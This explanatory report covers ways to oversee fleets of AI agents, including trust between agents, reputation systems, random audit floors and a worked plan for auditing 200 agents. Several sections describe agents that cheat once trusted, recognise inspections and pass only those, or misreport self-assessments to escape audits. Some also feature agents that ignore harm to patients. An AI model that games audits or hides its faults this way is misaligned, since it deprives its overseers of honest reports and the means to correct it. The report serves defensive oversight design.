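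These results follow from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment points in the same direction, but those testers missed so many dangerous commands even at the start that shorter sessions alone would have left more than four fifths unblocked. The testers probably also needed clearer prompts, or fewer and more important decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This may be because users think harder about plans, though plans may also need changing more often.

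Random inspections use the same limited attention as targeted ones. If a reviewer can inspect 50 tasks a day and the overseer wants five to be random, these should replace five targeted inspections. They should also be spread through the day. If the reviewer in Turan's model left the five random inspections until last, their detection rate would be 54%, compared with an average of 87% for the whole day. Most random inspections fall on trusted agents, so those agents would look better than they are because the reviewer was tired.

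## AI agents that check each other: trust as skipped verification

AI agents working in a team must each decide how much of the others' work to check before relying on it. Human reviewers scrutinised agents less as they gained experience with them, and many AI agents also come to check reliable teammates less. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this by charging agents for every check, so an agent that skipped one was taking a risk on its teammate's work.

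### A game in which every check costs a coin

Chen's agents play a series of escape-room games in teams of four. Each agent gets one simple arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers to form a password. An agent can see who supports each answer to the other puzzles, but not the answers themselves. In each round, it can pass, spend one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it too, or submit a password.

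A correct password lets all surviving agents escape with their remaining coins, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates one agent at random.

Three of the agents run the language model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script, so Chen controls when its answers are wrong. The others can only infer that D was wrong from conflicting answers or from the death of an agent that submitted a password.

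Some models check a lot whatever their teammates have done, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which carried nothing over between games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, counting only games in which D was right.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
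| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When D was always right, the first four models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than they did without memory. GPT-5.4 mini made about 40% fewer, and the small drop for Gemini Flash could be chance. Most of the dropped checks were on other agents, since D had received at most a quarter of all checks to begin with. The measure therefore reflects trust in the whole team as well as in D.

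By the end, some models hardly checked D. GPT-5.1 made 0.4 checks per game, and about 14% of them were of D, or one check every 17 games. In this game a wrong answer is soon noticed anyway, because it can kill the agent that uses it. If errors stayed hidden, a decline in D's work could go unnoticed for a long time with so little checking.

### After a failure

After D gave a wrong answer in the first game, Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro checked between 1.6 and 4.4 times as often as with a D that was always right. Chen concludes that an early failure holds back trust, but Sonnet checked equally often either way. Failures also reduced trust that had already formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game instead of 1.3.

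The models differed in whom they checked. GPT-5.1 raised D's share of its checks from 7% to 48%, and Gemini Pro from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet kept D's share at about a quarter, so teammates that had done nothing wrong were also checked more. Those extra checks are wasteful if only D is at fault, but sensible if instructions the agents share may have caused the fault.

Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Models began checking a reliable D less within a few games, but after a failure in the first game, most had not returned to the same low level of checking ten games later.

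The timing of failures also affected which agents the models checked, though it hardly changed the total number of checks. When D was wrong in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D and Opus 53%. When D was wrong in games 1 and 5, the figures were 24% and 37%.

By the end of the eleven games, D had been right nine times in a row after the early pair of failures, but only six times in a row after the separated ones. An overseer who gives old evidence less weight would be more suspicious of D after the separated failures, but the models were more suspicious after the early pair. Chen suggests that the agents remember a simplified story in which two failures in a row mean that D is unreliable. An AI overseer that relies on written notes about each agent could make the same mistake, which is a reason to record the number of faults and inspections.

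Chen ran each pattern of failures only ten times per model, and the version with a reliable D five times, so the comparisons between models are rough.

### Why constant checking also fails

In the runs where D sometimes failed, Gemini Flash made 5.6 checks per game and its agents survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks and its agents survived 84% of the time. Among Flash's agents, 99% of deaths happened because nobody submitted a password, and only 1% because someone submitted a wrong one. Chen therefore argues that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safe policy, since checking uses up coins and turns, and a team that keeps checking may never act.

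However, the game is designed to punish delay, and Chen did not make any model check more than it chose to, so Flash may have hesitated for other reasons. Opus made 45% more checks than GPT-5.1 and survived almost as often, so moderate checking mainly cost coins. An overseer can also avoid the delay by inspecting finished work, as long as mistakes can still be undone.

### When each agent leaves it to the others

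Agents in a team may also skip checks because no single agent is responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on several tasks. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. Because the goals conflict, the experiment shows which one the agents gave up.

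For this task, each team had a manager and eight coders, and each coder built one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but five points or less for two other Claude models.

Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Across all models, single agents' catch rate was 24.1 points higher than teams'. The gap shrinks to 18.4 points after adjusting for testing, 16.8 after also adjusting for noticing harm, and 3.9 after also adjusting for attempts to fix it. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

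Based on these figures, more testing would have closed only part of the gap. A larger part came from agents that saw the harm and ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else, though the exact split depends on the order in which the adjustments are made. The link was weaker when the task was to build a news recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

The best remedy was to appoint one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. Together, these raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The safety lead alone raised it by 26 points. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every coder to take responsibility for safety.

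Adding a second reviewer can reduce the number of faults caught if the two rely on each other. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of faults, but two who rely on each other catch only 50% each. Together they catch 75%, and less if they tend to miss the same faults. An overseer who uses AI agents for random inspections should therefore assign each inspection to a named agent with the power to stop or correct the work.

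### Lighter monitoring for reputable agents

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose making trust of this kind a formal part of markets in which AI agents hire each other. An agent's reputation would be a public record of its past work. Agents with poor reputations would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with good ones would work with "minimal intervention".

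The proposal has several safeguards that could reveal when an agent no longer deserves its reputation. Automatic "circuit breakers" would withdraw an agent's permissions if its reputation fell suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious. Clients could dispute a result within a set period, and errors found later would still lower the agent's score. But a reputation falls only after somebody finds a fault, and to dispute a result, a client has to notice the problem and put down a deposit.

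Mandatory verification for certain kinds of task, such as payments or handling health data, depends less on reputation than the other safeguards do. It resembles a random audit floor, but it covers every task of those kinds and no others. A reputable agent doing other work could keep its reputation for a long time if its errors were hard to notice. Inspecting a small random share of all tasks would close this gap.

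Tomašev and colleagues also warn that agents could build a reputation by accepting only easy work. Suppose an agent fails 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and has done 950 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Its overall failure rate is about 2%, which is a poor guide to how it would handle the next hard task. The researchers suggest separate credentials for separate skills.

If agent A hires B, and B hires C, A would rely on B's signed report about C's work. If B barely checked that work because C has a good reputation, the report is weak evidence that the work is good. A could find out how well B checked by repeating a random sample of B's checks.

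### When cheating pays

The proposal would work less well if agents, or the companies that supply them, took advantage of lighter monitoring. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, modelled developers who might. A developer earns b in each round that a user adopts its AI system. Safe development costs c per round, while an unsafe developer pays a penalty v instead. Users who check drop an unsafe system after one round. Over r rounds, developers earn these averages per round:

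| | Users never check | Users check |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | b − c | b − c |
| Unsafe developer | b − v | (b − v)/r |

If users never check, unsafe development earns more than safe development when c > v. If they do check, it earns more only when (b − v)/r > b − c. Bashir and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 0.5, v = 0.1 and r = 10. With these values, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from users who never check and 0.39 from users who do, while a safe developer earns 3.5 from both. If all users adopt at first, safe development earns more as long as more than about 11% of them check.

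But each user would prefer to leave the checking to others, because when developers are safe, a user who never checks gets the same benefit as one who does, without the effort. In a simulation where strategies with higher payoffs spread, all developers became safe if checking lowered a user's payoff only slightly. When each check lowered it by 0.5, an eighth of the user's benefit from a safe system, safety rose and fell in cycles. When each check lowered it by 1, developers became unsafe and users stopped using the technology.

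Safe development was more robust when simulated users and developers learned by trial and error. It survived at a cost of 1, weakened at 1.5 and collapsed at 2. But when users and developers chose strategies at random 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. The random choices probably helped in the same way as an audit floor, since three of the five user strategies involve checking and so some users always kept checking.

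Developers in this model are safe or unsafe from the start, so none of them cheats only after winning trust. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, include a player that does. It cooperates until its partner stops checking every round, then cheats until the partner catches it. If the partner still checks with probability p and n rounds remain, the player cheats for an average of

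(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p

rounds. With 50 rounds left, that is about 10 rounds if p is 10%, and about 40 if p is 1%.

Suppose cheating earns twice as much per round as cooperating, and the player earns nothing after the partner catches the cheating. With 50 rounds left, cheating earns more overall than cooperating only if p is below about 3%. With ten rounds left, the threshold rises to about 17%, because the player has less future income to lose. By this reasoning, a supplier whose contract is about to end needs closer inspection than one that expects years of further business.

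### When a reputation is worth more spent than kept

A good reputation brings an agent more business, which also gives it more to steal. In the model of Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, an honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business in every period. It can instead cheat once, take a share θ of its current business and start again under a new identity. If income in the next period is worth β times as much as income now, a unit of honest business is worth f/(1 − β) in the long run. When reputations change slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

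θ > f / (1 − β)

In most of their numerical examples, θ is 0.7 and f is 0.06. If β is 0.9, a unit of honest business is worth 0.6, so a better reputation increases the temptation. If β is 0.95, it is worth 1.2, and a better reputation reduces the temptation.

Whether cheating is profitable also depends on the cost of a new identity, because an agent that replaces its identity leaves its bad record behind. Suppose β is 0.9 and business is scaled so that the most an agent can attract is 1. The formulas then imply that cheating is profitable for every agent if a new identity is free, for agents with more than about 45% of the maximum business if it costs 0.05, and for no agent if it costs more than about 0.11.

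Making an agent start again punishes it more than adding one bad review to its record. Gatta and colleagues find that an agent that keeps its identity also keeps much of the value of its long record, which makes cheating more attractive. An overseer should therefore reset the rating of an agent caught cheating to the lowest level, and tie that rating to something harder to replace than an account name, such as the company that supplies the agent. New identities should start under close inspection.

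In the model, cheating always damages the agent's reputation. But an overseer that allocates inspections by rating is least likely to catch cheating by reputable agents, which may have the most to gain from it.

### Misjudged and opportunistic agents

A *misjudged* agent, such as agent A in the opening example, fails at a steady rate, but luck has made its record look better than that rate. An *opportunistic* agent works well only until the overseer trusts it. Its good rating was accurate at the time, so reading the early record more cautiously would not have revealed the problem.

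Auditing a small minimum share of tasks at random is a slow way to discover that an agent has been misjudged. If the overseer inspects 2% of an agent's tasks and the agent fails 10% of all its tasks, an inspection will find a failure about once every 500 tasks.

The same floor also helps catch an opportunistic agent if the agent can't tell which tasks the overseer will inspect. An agent that cheats on every task gets caught after 50 tasks on average. But if it can always tell, it will never get caught, and each clean inspection will make its rating more secure. If an agent recognises 80% of inspections and passes those, but fails 10% of all other tasks, inspections will show a failure rate of only 2%. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct this, because the inspected tasks no longer represent the rest. Seeded tests would not reveal it either, because they measure how well inspectors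 find faults, and this agent leaves few faults in the tasks they inspect.

Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour, so AI agents might also behave differently when they are inspected. The simplest defence, as in Wald and Wolfowitz's factory plan, is to choose tasks for inspection only after the agent has finished them. If an inspector has to watch the work as it happens, the agent should see the same files, tools and messages as it does when no one is watching.

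An overseer can also test whether an agent is misjudged or opportunistic by announcing some inspections and hiding others. Suppose it picks 200 tasks at random for announced inspections and another 200 for hidden ones. A misjudged agent that fails 10% of its tasks will fail about 20 in each group. An opportunistic agent may fail none of the announced tasks and 20 of the hidden ones.

If an agent was simply misjudged, correcting its rating is enough, because the usual allocation rule will then send it more inspections. But an opportunistic agent that can see the inspections will behave well during them and earn back its good rating. The overseer should therefore rate such an agent only on hidden inspections and limit how much damage it can do in a single task.

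## An audit experiment on language models: a floor the model cannot influence

What an agent reports about its own work can influence how often it is inspected. A coding agent may mark a change as low-risk, and a research agent may state how confident it is in a result. An overseer short of time will look first at the work the agent describes as doubtful, so an agent can avoid inspection by reporting fewer doubts.

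### Checking which facts changed an answer

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in language models that explain their own answers. A model answers a question made up of separate factors, such as the numbers in a maths problem, then scores each factor from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the answer. To check a score, a verifier changes only that factor and sees whether the answer changes. The factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that such a change alters the answer.

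In one example, the model must say which of two job candidates is more likely to be hired. It picks candidate A and reports an influence of 0.1 for the candidates' identity and 0.9 for the job's requirements. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" doesn't change the answer, so identity has an influence of 0. Removing the requirement for punctuality changes the answer to candidate B, so the requirements have an influence of 1.

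Every change means running the model again, so the verifier can afford to audit only some factors and makes just three changes to each. For each audited factor, the model loses the square of the difference between its report p and the measured influence. With n changes, the average loss is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first term is zero if the report is true. The second is noise from measuring the influence with so few changes, and it is the same whatever the model reports. If Δ is 0.5 and n is 3, the average penalty per audit is 0.083 for a truthful model and 0.333 for a model that reports 0. So if the verifier chooses factors without looking at the reports, a truthful report gives the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

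### How a false report prevents its own audit

A verifier with a small budget might prefer to audit the factors that the model calls important. Under proportional auditing, a budget of k audits gives factor j

k · pⱼ / (sum of all reports)

audits on average. Suppose an answer depends on experience and punctuality, each with an influence of 0.5, and the verifier can make one audit.

1. The model reports 0.5 for both. Whichever factor the verifier audits, the noise costs the model 0.083 on average.
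2. The model lowers its report for experience to 0. This is false, but the verifier no longer audits experience, so the lie costs nothing. The audit goes to punctuality and still costs 0.083.
3. The model lowers its report for punctuality to 0 as well. The verifier now has no reported importance to follow and audits nothing, so the model loses nothing.

The scoring rule would punish both lies, but only in an audit, and the lies prevent the audit.

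Step 3 relies on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that a verifier makes no audits when every report is zero. If the verifier instead picked factors at random in that case, the model could avoid this by reporting 0.01 for one factor that had no influence and 0 for everything else. Every audit would then go to this decoy and carry a penalty of only 0.0001. Similarly, an agent could keep a reviewer busy with warnings about harmless steps.

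Giving the model a bonus for each reported factor that the verifier audits creates the opposite problem. The model then gains by reporting that irrelevant factors mattered, as long as the bonus exceeds the penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the model's best report for an irrelevant factor was about 0.39.

### Reserving part of the budget

Zhang and colleagues' solution is a mixed rule, which spreads a share α of the budget evenly over all m factors and lets the rest follow the reports. Factor j then gets

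α · k/m + (1 − α) · k · pⱼ / (sum of all reports)

audits on average. With one audit, five factors and α at 10%, every factor has at least a 2% chance of an audit, and the model can't lower it. The verifier needs no extra budget.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules by simulating an agent that works out which report maximizes its reward. The simulation used influences measured from 4,000 answers that real models gave to questions about social bias, arithmetic, documents and general knowledge.

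| Audit rule | Factors reported truthfully |
|---|---|
| Proportional to reports | 63.1% |
| Proportional, with a bonus | 36.5% |
| Mixed, with a 10% floor | about 98% |
| Independent of reports | 100% |

The 63.1% figure overstates how well proportional auditing did. The bonus rewards exaggerating factors that had no influence, and with it the agent exaggerated 63.1% of factors. It therefore seems that 63.1% of factors had no influence, so 0 was the true report for them. Under proportional auditing, the agent probably reported 0 for everything, which was true for those factors but hid every factor that mattered.

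The pattern was similar with two other proper scoring rules, so the squared penalty is not to blame.

### How real models responded

Zhang and colleagues also tested five commercial models, three from Qwen and two from DeepSeek. Each model chose from a menu of reports, including the truth, all zeros and exaggerated scores. When the menu showed the expected payoff of each report, the models nearly always chose all zeros under proportional auditing and the truth under report-independent auditing. The models had been told to maximise their reward, so this shows little more than that they can pick the highest number.

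In repeated games with feedback on the models' scores, proportional auditing led to somewhat more hiding, most clearly in the two strongest models. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of the direction in which models adapt, not of a settled strategy. The models adapted much less when they had only a description of the audit rule.

A floor is useful even if the model isn't trying to avoid audits. In one question, Helen does badly on the maths part of an interview and John does well, and the model has to say who is good at maths. A DeepSeek model answered "John" and reported that gender had no influence, but changing the gender changed the answer. The model may have made an honest mistake about what influenced it, but under proportional auditing the verifier would still never have checked gender.

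### Hiding only some of the truth

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model gets a higher reward for reporting truthfully than for reporting all zeros when α is above a threshold. Their theorem does not cover a model that hides some factors and reports others truthfully, which can get a higher reward than either strategy.

Suppose that experience has an influence of 0.5 and punctuality an influence of 1. Every change to punctuality alters the answer, so measuring its influence involves no noise. With one audit and a 10% floor, the mixed rule gives these average losses:

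| Report | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Truth about both | 0.029 |
| Zero for both | 0.067 |
| Zero for experience, truth about punctuality | 0.017 |

The model does best by hiding experience. Punctuality then receives 95% of the audits, and the model loses nothing by reporting it truthfully. The theorem's threshold for this example is about 4%, but the floor has to be above 18% before telling the truth is better for the model than hiding experience. Even with a 20% floor, the model does slightly better by reporting 0.45 for experience than by reporting 0.5.

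In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, truthful reporting did better than every partial distortion they tested once the floor was at least 10%. Their questions may have left the agent little to gain from distortion. In all four cases they describe in detail, every measured influence is 0 or 1, so the agent had no noise to avoid.

A verifier can remove the incentive in two ways. One is inverse-probability weighting, which divides each penalty by the factor's audit probability. A factor half as likely to be audited then carries twice the penalty, so the model gains nothing by steering audits elsewhere. The other is to subtract an estimate of the noise from each penalty. If a share D of the n changes altered the answer, D(1 − D)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate. Truthful reports then receive zero penalty on average, however often the verifier audits them. With either correction, the model does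 best by reporting truthfully for any floor above zero.

### Rare audits make weighted payments erratic

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures a drawback of weighting in a setting where agents gain by exaggerating. Six agents each offer a contribution and report how likely it is to be relevant, and a platform selects the two with the highest reports.

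When language models learned that selection would benefit them, their reported confidence rose by 0.22 on average. Of the agents that would otherwise have missed the cut, 96% raised their reports enough to make it. Adding a penalty for inaccuracy reduced the average rise to 0.07, but 52% still made the cut. These models had no table of payoffs, and they may have found it easier to see that high reports win selection than that low reports avoid audits.

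Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to cancel the benefit of selection and score reports against audited outcomes. The platform sets each audit probability before it sees the reports, then divides the payment for each audited report by that probability. If the probability is 10%, a payment of 1 becomes a 10% chance of receiving 10. The average payment is still 1, but the standard deviation is 3.

In replays with a 10% audit rate, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing on a web-search task and 30 times as high on a database task. The platform audited nobody in about 53% of rounds, as expected with six agents that each have a 90% chance of not being audited.

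This would not matter to an agent that cares only about its average payment, but a company that supplies agents may be unable to pay ten times the normal penalty. If a contract caps penalties at five times the normal amount, a 10% audit rate produces only half the intended average penalty. Erratic rewards would probably also slow a model's training.

A small floor makes this worse because it gives the largest weights to the factors least likely to be audited. With one audit, ten factors and a 10% floor, a factor that the model reports as 0 has a 1% chance of an audit and a weight of 100. Subtracting the noise avoids such weights but requires the verifier to measure each audited factor at least twice.

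### Were a few checks enough to keep a trader honest?

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) reports that very light auditing can work. In its simulation, one language model acts as a trader and proposes deals to another, which acts as a risk manager. Each proposal includes up to four checkable claims, such as that the deal's risk is within the limit. The risk manager audits 30% of proposals.

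When each audit checked one randomly chosen claim, 0.6% of approved deals broke the rules, compared with 1.0% when each audit checked all four claims. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of a random check deters false claims throughout the report.

But the audits may explain little of this. Fewer than 1% of approved deals broke the rules even when the risk manager audited nothing. In the standard setting, the trader gains 1 from a bad deal that goes through and loses 2 if an audit exposes it, so the chance of detection must be at least a third to deter cheating, ignoring the small cost of writing the claims. Auditing 30% of proposals is not enough, even if every audit exposes the lie. If the trader makes one false claim and the audit checks one of the four claims, the chance of detection is 7.5%. Something else probably kept the trader honest, such as the model's training or a lack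 of chances to cheat, since about half the proposals were borderline deals that complied with the rules.

The audit results are also hard to explain. About 26% of the four-claim audits failed. If the trader was reporting in the same way, at least 6% of the one-claim audits should have failed too, but none did.

Bańka and Chudziak suggest that in repeated dealings, the risk manager could let the audit probability fall towards zero for traders with a reputation for truthful claims. Their experiment does not test this, because each deal is separate. Without a minimum audit probability, this policy would be another way for trust to become self-confirming.

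### Employers who kept their own injury records

American workplace inspections show that people do respond when their own reports decide who gets inspected. From 1981, inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began each factory visit by calculating the injury rate from the employer's own log. If the rate was below the national manufacturing average, they left without inspecting the workplace.

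In *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, Ruser and Smith (1988) compared states and industries with and without this policy. They estimated that it lowered reported injury rates by 5% to 14% at the plants it could affect. They used only plants that had not been inspected, so inspections can't explain the fall.

In 1986, OSHA began to inspect every tenth workplace fully, whatever its injury rate. GAO's *Assuring Accuracy in Employer Injury and Illness Records* (1988) reviewed 148 of these inspections. Fifty were at workplaces that the old policy would have exempted, and inspectors found serious violations at 60% of them. They found serious violations at 76% of the workplaces with average or higher injury rates, but the difference could be due to chance. A good rating based on the employer's own log was therefore weak evidence of a safe workplace.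 Without the extra inspections, OSHA could have kept relying on it for years. One employer that OSHA fined $690,000 for its record-keeping had twice avoided a full inspection because of its log.

OSHA still uses employers' reports to target workplaces with high or rising injury rates, but it now also checks workplaces that report low rates or nothing at all. *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) describes one random sample of workplaces with low rates, drawn to check their data, and another of those that failed to report. Sampling employers that did not report closes the loophole in Zhang and colleagues' proportional rule, which lets a model that reports nothing escape every audit.

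### Why 10% is not a general constant

The floor that Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires depends on the case. If every factor has the same influence Δ, truth beats all zeros only when

α > (1 − Δ) / (1 − Δ + nΔ)

| Influence of every factor | Floor needed with 3 changes per audit | Floor needed with 10 changes per audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 47% |

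The floor has to be higher when influences are small, because hiding a small influence adds little to the penalty but still avoids audits. It also has to be higher when few factors matter. If one factor in ten has an influence of 0.5 and the others have none, the threshold with three changes is 77%, because an evenly spread floor rarely reaches the factor that matters.

The same formula gives an even less encouraging result for agents that report how likely their work is to be faulty. Inspecting a task resembles inspecting a single change (n = 1), since the task is either faulty or not. Suppose each task has a 4% chance of being faulty, the overseer inspects tasks in proportion to the risk the agent reports, and inspectors recognise every fault. The agent's average penalty per inspection is 0.0384 if it truthfully reports 4% and 0.04 if it reports zero. Reporting zero therefore raises the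 penalty per inspection only slightly, but with a 10% floor it avoids 90% of the inspections. An agent that reports truthfully has a lower total penalty only if the floor is above 96%.

Weighting would make truthful reporting the agent's best choice here too, but its advantage would average only 0.0016 per task. At a 1% chance of inspection, a single fault found in a task that the agent reported as zero risk would bring a penalty of 100. The agent would need a very long record to detect such a small advantage among large, rare penalties. The noise correction cannot be used because it requires at least two measurements, and each task happens only once.

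An overseer of AI agents can avoid most of this by basing ratings on inspections that it selects without regard to the agents' reports. The reports can still direct some targeted inspections, but an agent should not get a better rating for reporting no problems. The size of the floor then depends mainly on how quickly the overseer needs to detect a bad agent.

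## A worked allocation for a company with 200 AI agents

Suppose a company runs 200 AI agents that each do 1,000 tasks a month, and its reviewers can inspect 4,000 of the 200,000 tasks. The overseer rates 160 agents low-risk and 40 high-risk. On average, the low-risk agents fail 0.5% of their tasks and the high-risk agents fail 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but they let us estimate how many inspections a minimum rate of random audits would use and how soon those audits would expose a bad agent.

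### What the floor costs

Under Rule A, the overseer sends all 4,000 reviews to the high-risk agents. Under Rule B, the overseer reserves 800 for randomly chosen tasks by the low-risk agents, five per agent. If reviewers recognise every fault, the monthly results are:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per high-risk agent | 100 | 80 |
| Reviews per low-risk agent | 0 | 5 |
| Faults found in high-risk agents' work | 200 | 160 |
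| Faults found in low-risk agents' work | 0 | 4 |

The floor loses 40 finds and adds 4, so the total falls by 18%. In Henderson and colleagues' tax simulation, making a fifth of audits random reduced revenue by only about 11%. The loss is larger here because all high-risk agents are equally risky, so the overseer can't make room for random reviews by dropping less promising targeted ones. With finer ratings, a method like Adaptive Bin Sampling could reduce the loss.

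The fleet produces about 2,800 faults a month. Reviews directly catch 7% of them under Rule A and 6% under Rule B, so most of the value of a review comes from what the company learns from it and can fix.

Under Rule B, the overseer learns how often the low-risk agents fail. Each of their tasks has a 0.5% chance of review, so each of the four faults found counts as 200, for an estimated total of 800. After one month, the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate runs from about 0.14% to 1.3%. After a year at the same rate, it narrows to between about 0.37% and 0.66%. Under Rule A, the overseer would have only old records for agents that do 80% of the work.

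### How long one bad agent can go unnoticed

Let p be an agent's failure rate and d the detection rate. A random review exposes a fault with probability pd. The review exposes nothing with probability 1 − pd, and n independent reviews all expose nothing with probability (1 − pd)^n. The chance of at least one find is therefore

1 − (1 − pd)^n

Suppose one of the low-risk agents actually fails 2% of its tasks. With five reviews a month and reviewers who catch every failure, the monthly chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. The table also shows an agent that fails 10% of its tasks, and includes the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's test of permission prompts.

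| Detection rate | 2% agent: chance of a find per month | 2% agent: months to reach 95% | 10% agent: chance of a find per month | 10% agent: months to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.6% | 30 | 41% | 6 |
| 50% | 4.9% | 60 | 23% | 12 |
| 13.6% | 1.4% | 220 | 7% | 44 |

A floor of five reviews is therefore enough to find agents that fail 10% of the time, but it is slow to find agents that fail less often. Reviewers who never miss a failure in the work they check would need to do 13 reviews per agent each month to have a 95% chance of finding, within a year, the agent that fails 2% of the time. That would take 2,080 reviews a month, over half the budget. Bodkin and colleagues use the same calculation, also assuming perfect detection, to plan their comprehension audits. They conclude that when failures are uncommon, auditors need warning signs as well as random selection.

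Raising the detection rate also shortens the wait. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives the combined detection rate of several independent checks as one minus the product of their miss rates. If an AI reviewer catches 60% of faults and a person independently catches 50%, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, and the wait for the 2% agent falls from 60 months to about 37.

That gain depends on the two reviewers missing different faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models make more similar errors, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent may therefore add little.

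A single find is also weak evidence against an agent. The low-risk agents produce about four finds a month even when nothing is wrong, while the 2% agent produces one about every ten months. The overseer can follow up each find by reviewing 50 more of that agent's recent tasks, chosen at random from its log. An agent that fails 2% of the time has a 64% chance of showing another fault, compared with 22% for an agent that fails 0.5%. Each month, four follow-ups take 200 reviews and wrongly move about one good agent into the high-risk group, where closer inspection will soon correct the mistake.

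### When agents share a model

The floor detects a problem much faster when it affects many agents at once. Suppose all 160 low-risk agents run on the same model, and an update raises their failure rate from 0.5% to 2%. The 800 random reviews will find about 16 faults in the first month instead of four. At the normal failure rate, a month with ten or more faults would occur only about once in ten years.

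Such an update would add 2,400 faults a month. If complaints would take three months to reveal the problem and random reviews would take two weeks, the floor prevents about 6,000 faults. Reviewers find 36 fewer faults a month with the floor in place, so if all faults are equally harmful, the floor is worthwhile if an update like this happens at least once in 14 years. A single agent that fails 2% of its tasks adds only 15 faults a month, which would not justify the floor.

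The overseer might notice the update under Rule A too, if the high-risk agents run on the same model. If their failure rate also rose by 1.5 percentage points, the 4,000 targeted reviews would find 260 faults instead of 200. The floor is most useful when the trusted agents use a different model from the high-risk agents or do different work.

The number of reviews needed to detect a shared fault does not grow with the size of the fleet. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about auditing companies that sell access to a language model and might secretly substitute a cheaper one. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each audit of a cheating response has a 1% chance of exposing it, about 3,000 random audits give a 95% chance of detection, however many requests the provider serves. Likewise, 800 reviews would expose the faulty update as quickly in a fleet ten times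 as large. But each agent would then get a review only every two months, so finding one bad agent would take ten times as long.

Agents on the same model tend to fail together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they got the same questions wrong, while ten agents on different models were equivalent to about 2.2. A fault in one agent's work is therefore a good reason to check other agents on the same model. But reviewing ten of them on the same task reveals little more than reviewing one, so the random reviews should cover varied work.

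Agents can share instructions, tool definitions and reference documents as well as a model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends tracking versions of all of these, since a change to any of them can affect every agent that uses it. Buying models from several companies may not remove the risk that agents fail together. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. An overseer who finds a fault in one model should therefore test the others on the same task.

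Pooling can also hide problems. If one agent fails 2% of its tasks, the average failure rate for all 160 rises only from 0.50% to 0.51%. A fault in one type of task can be equally hard to see. Suppose 1% of the low-risk agents' tasks involve changing customers' bank details, and the agents start failing 10% of these. The 800 reviews will include about eight such tasks, with a 57% chance that at least one is faulty. If the overseer reserves 50 of the 800 reviews for bank details, that chance rises above 99%, and each agent still gets almost five reviews of its other work.

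The overseer should therefore set a minimum number of reviews for each model version and each important type of task, as well as for each agent. One review can count towards all three minimums, so this need not triple the work.

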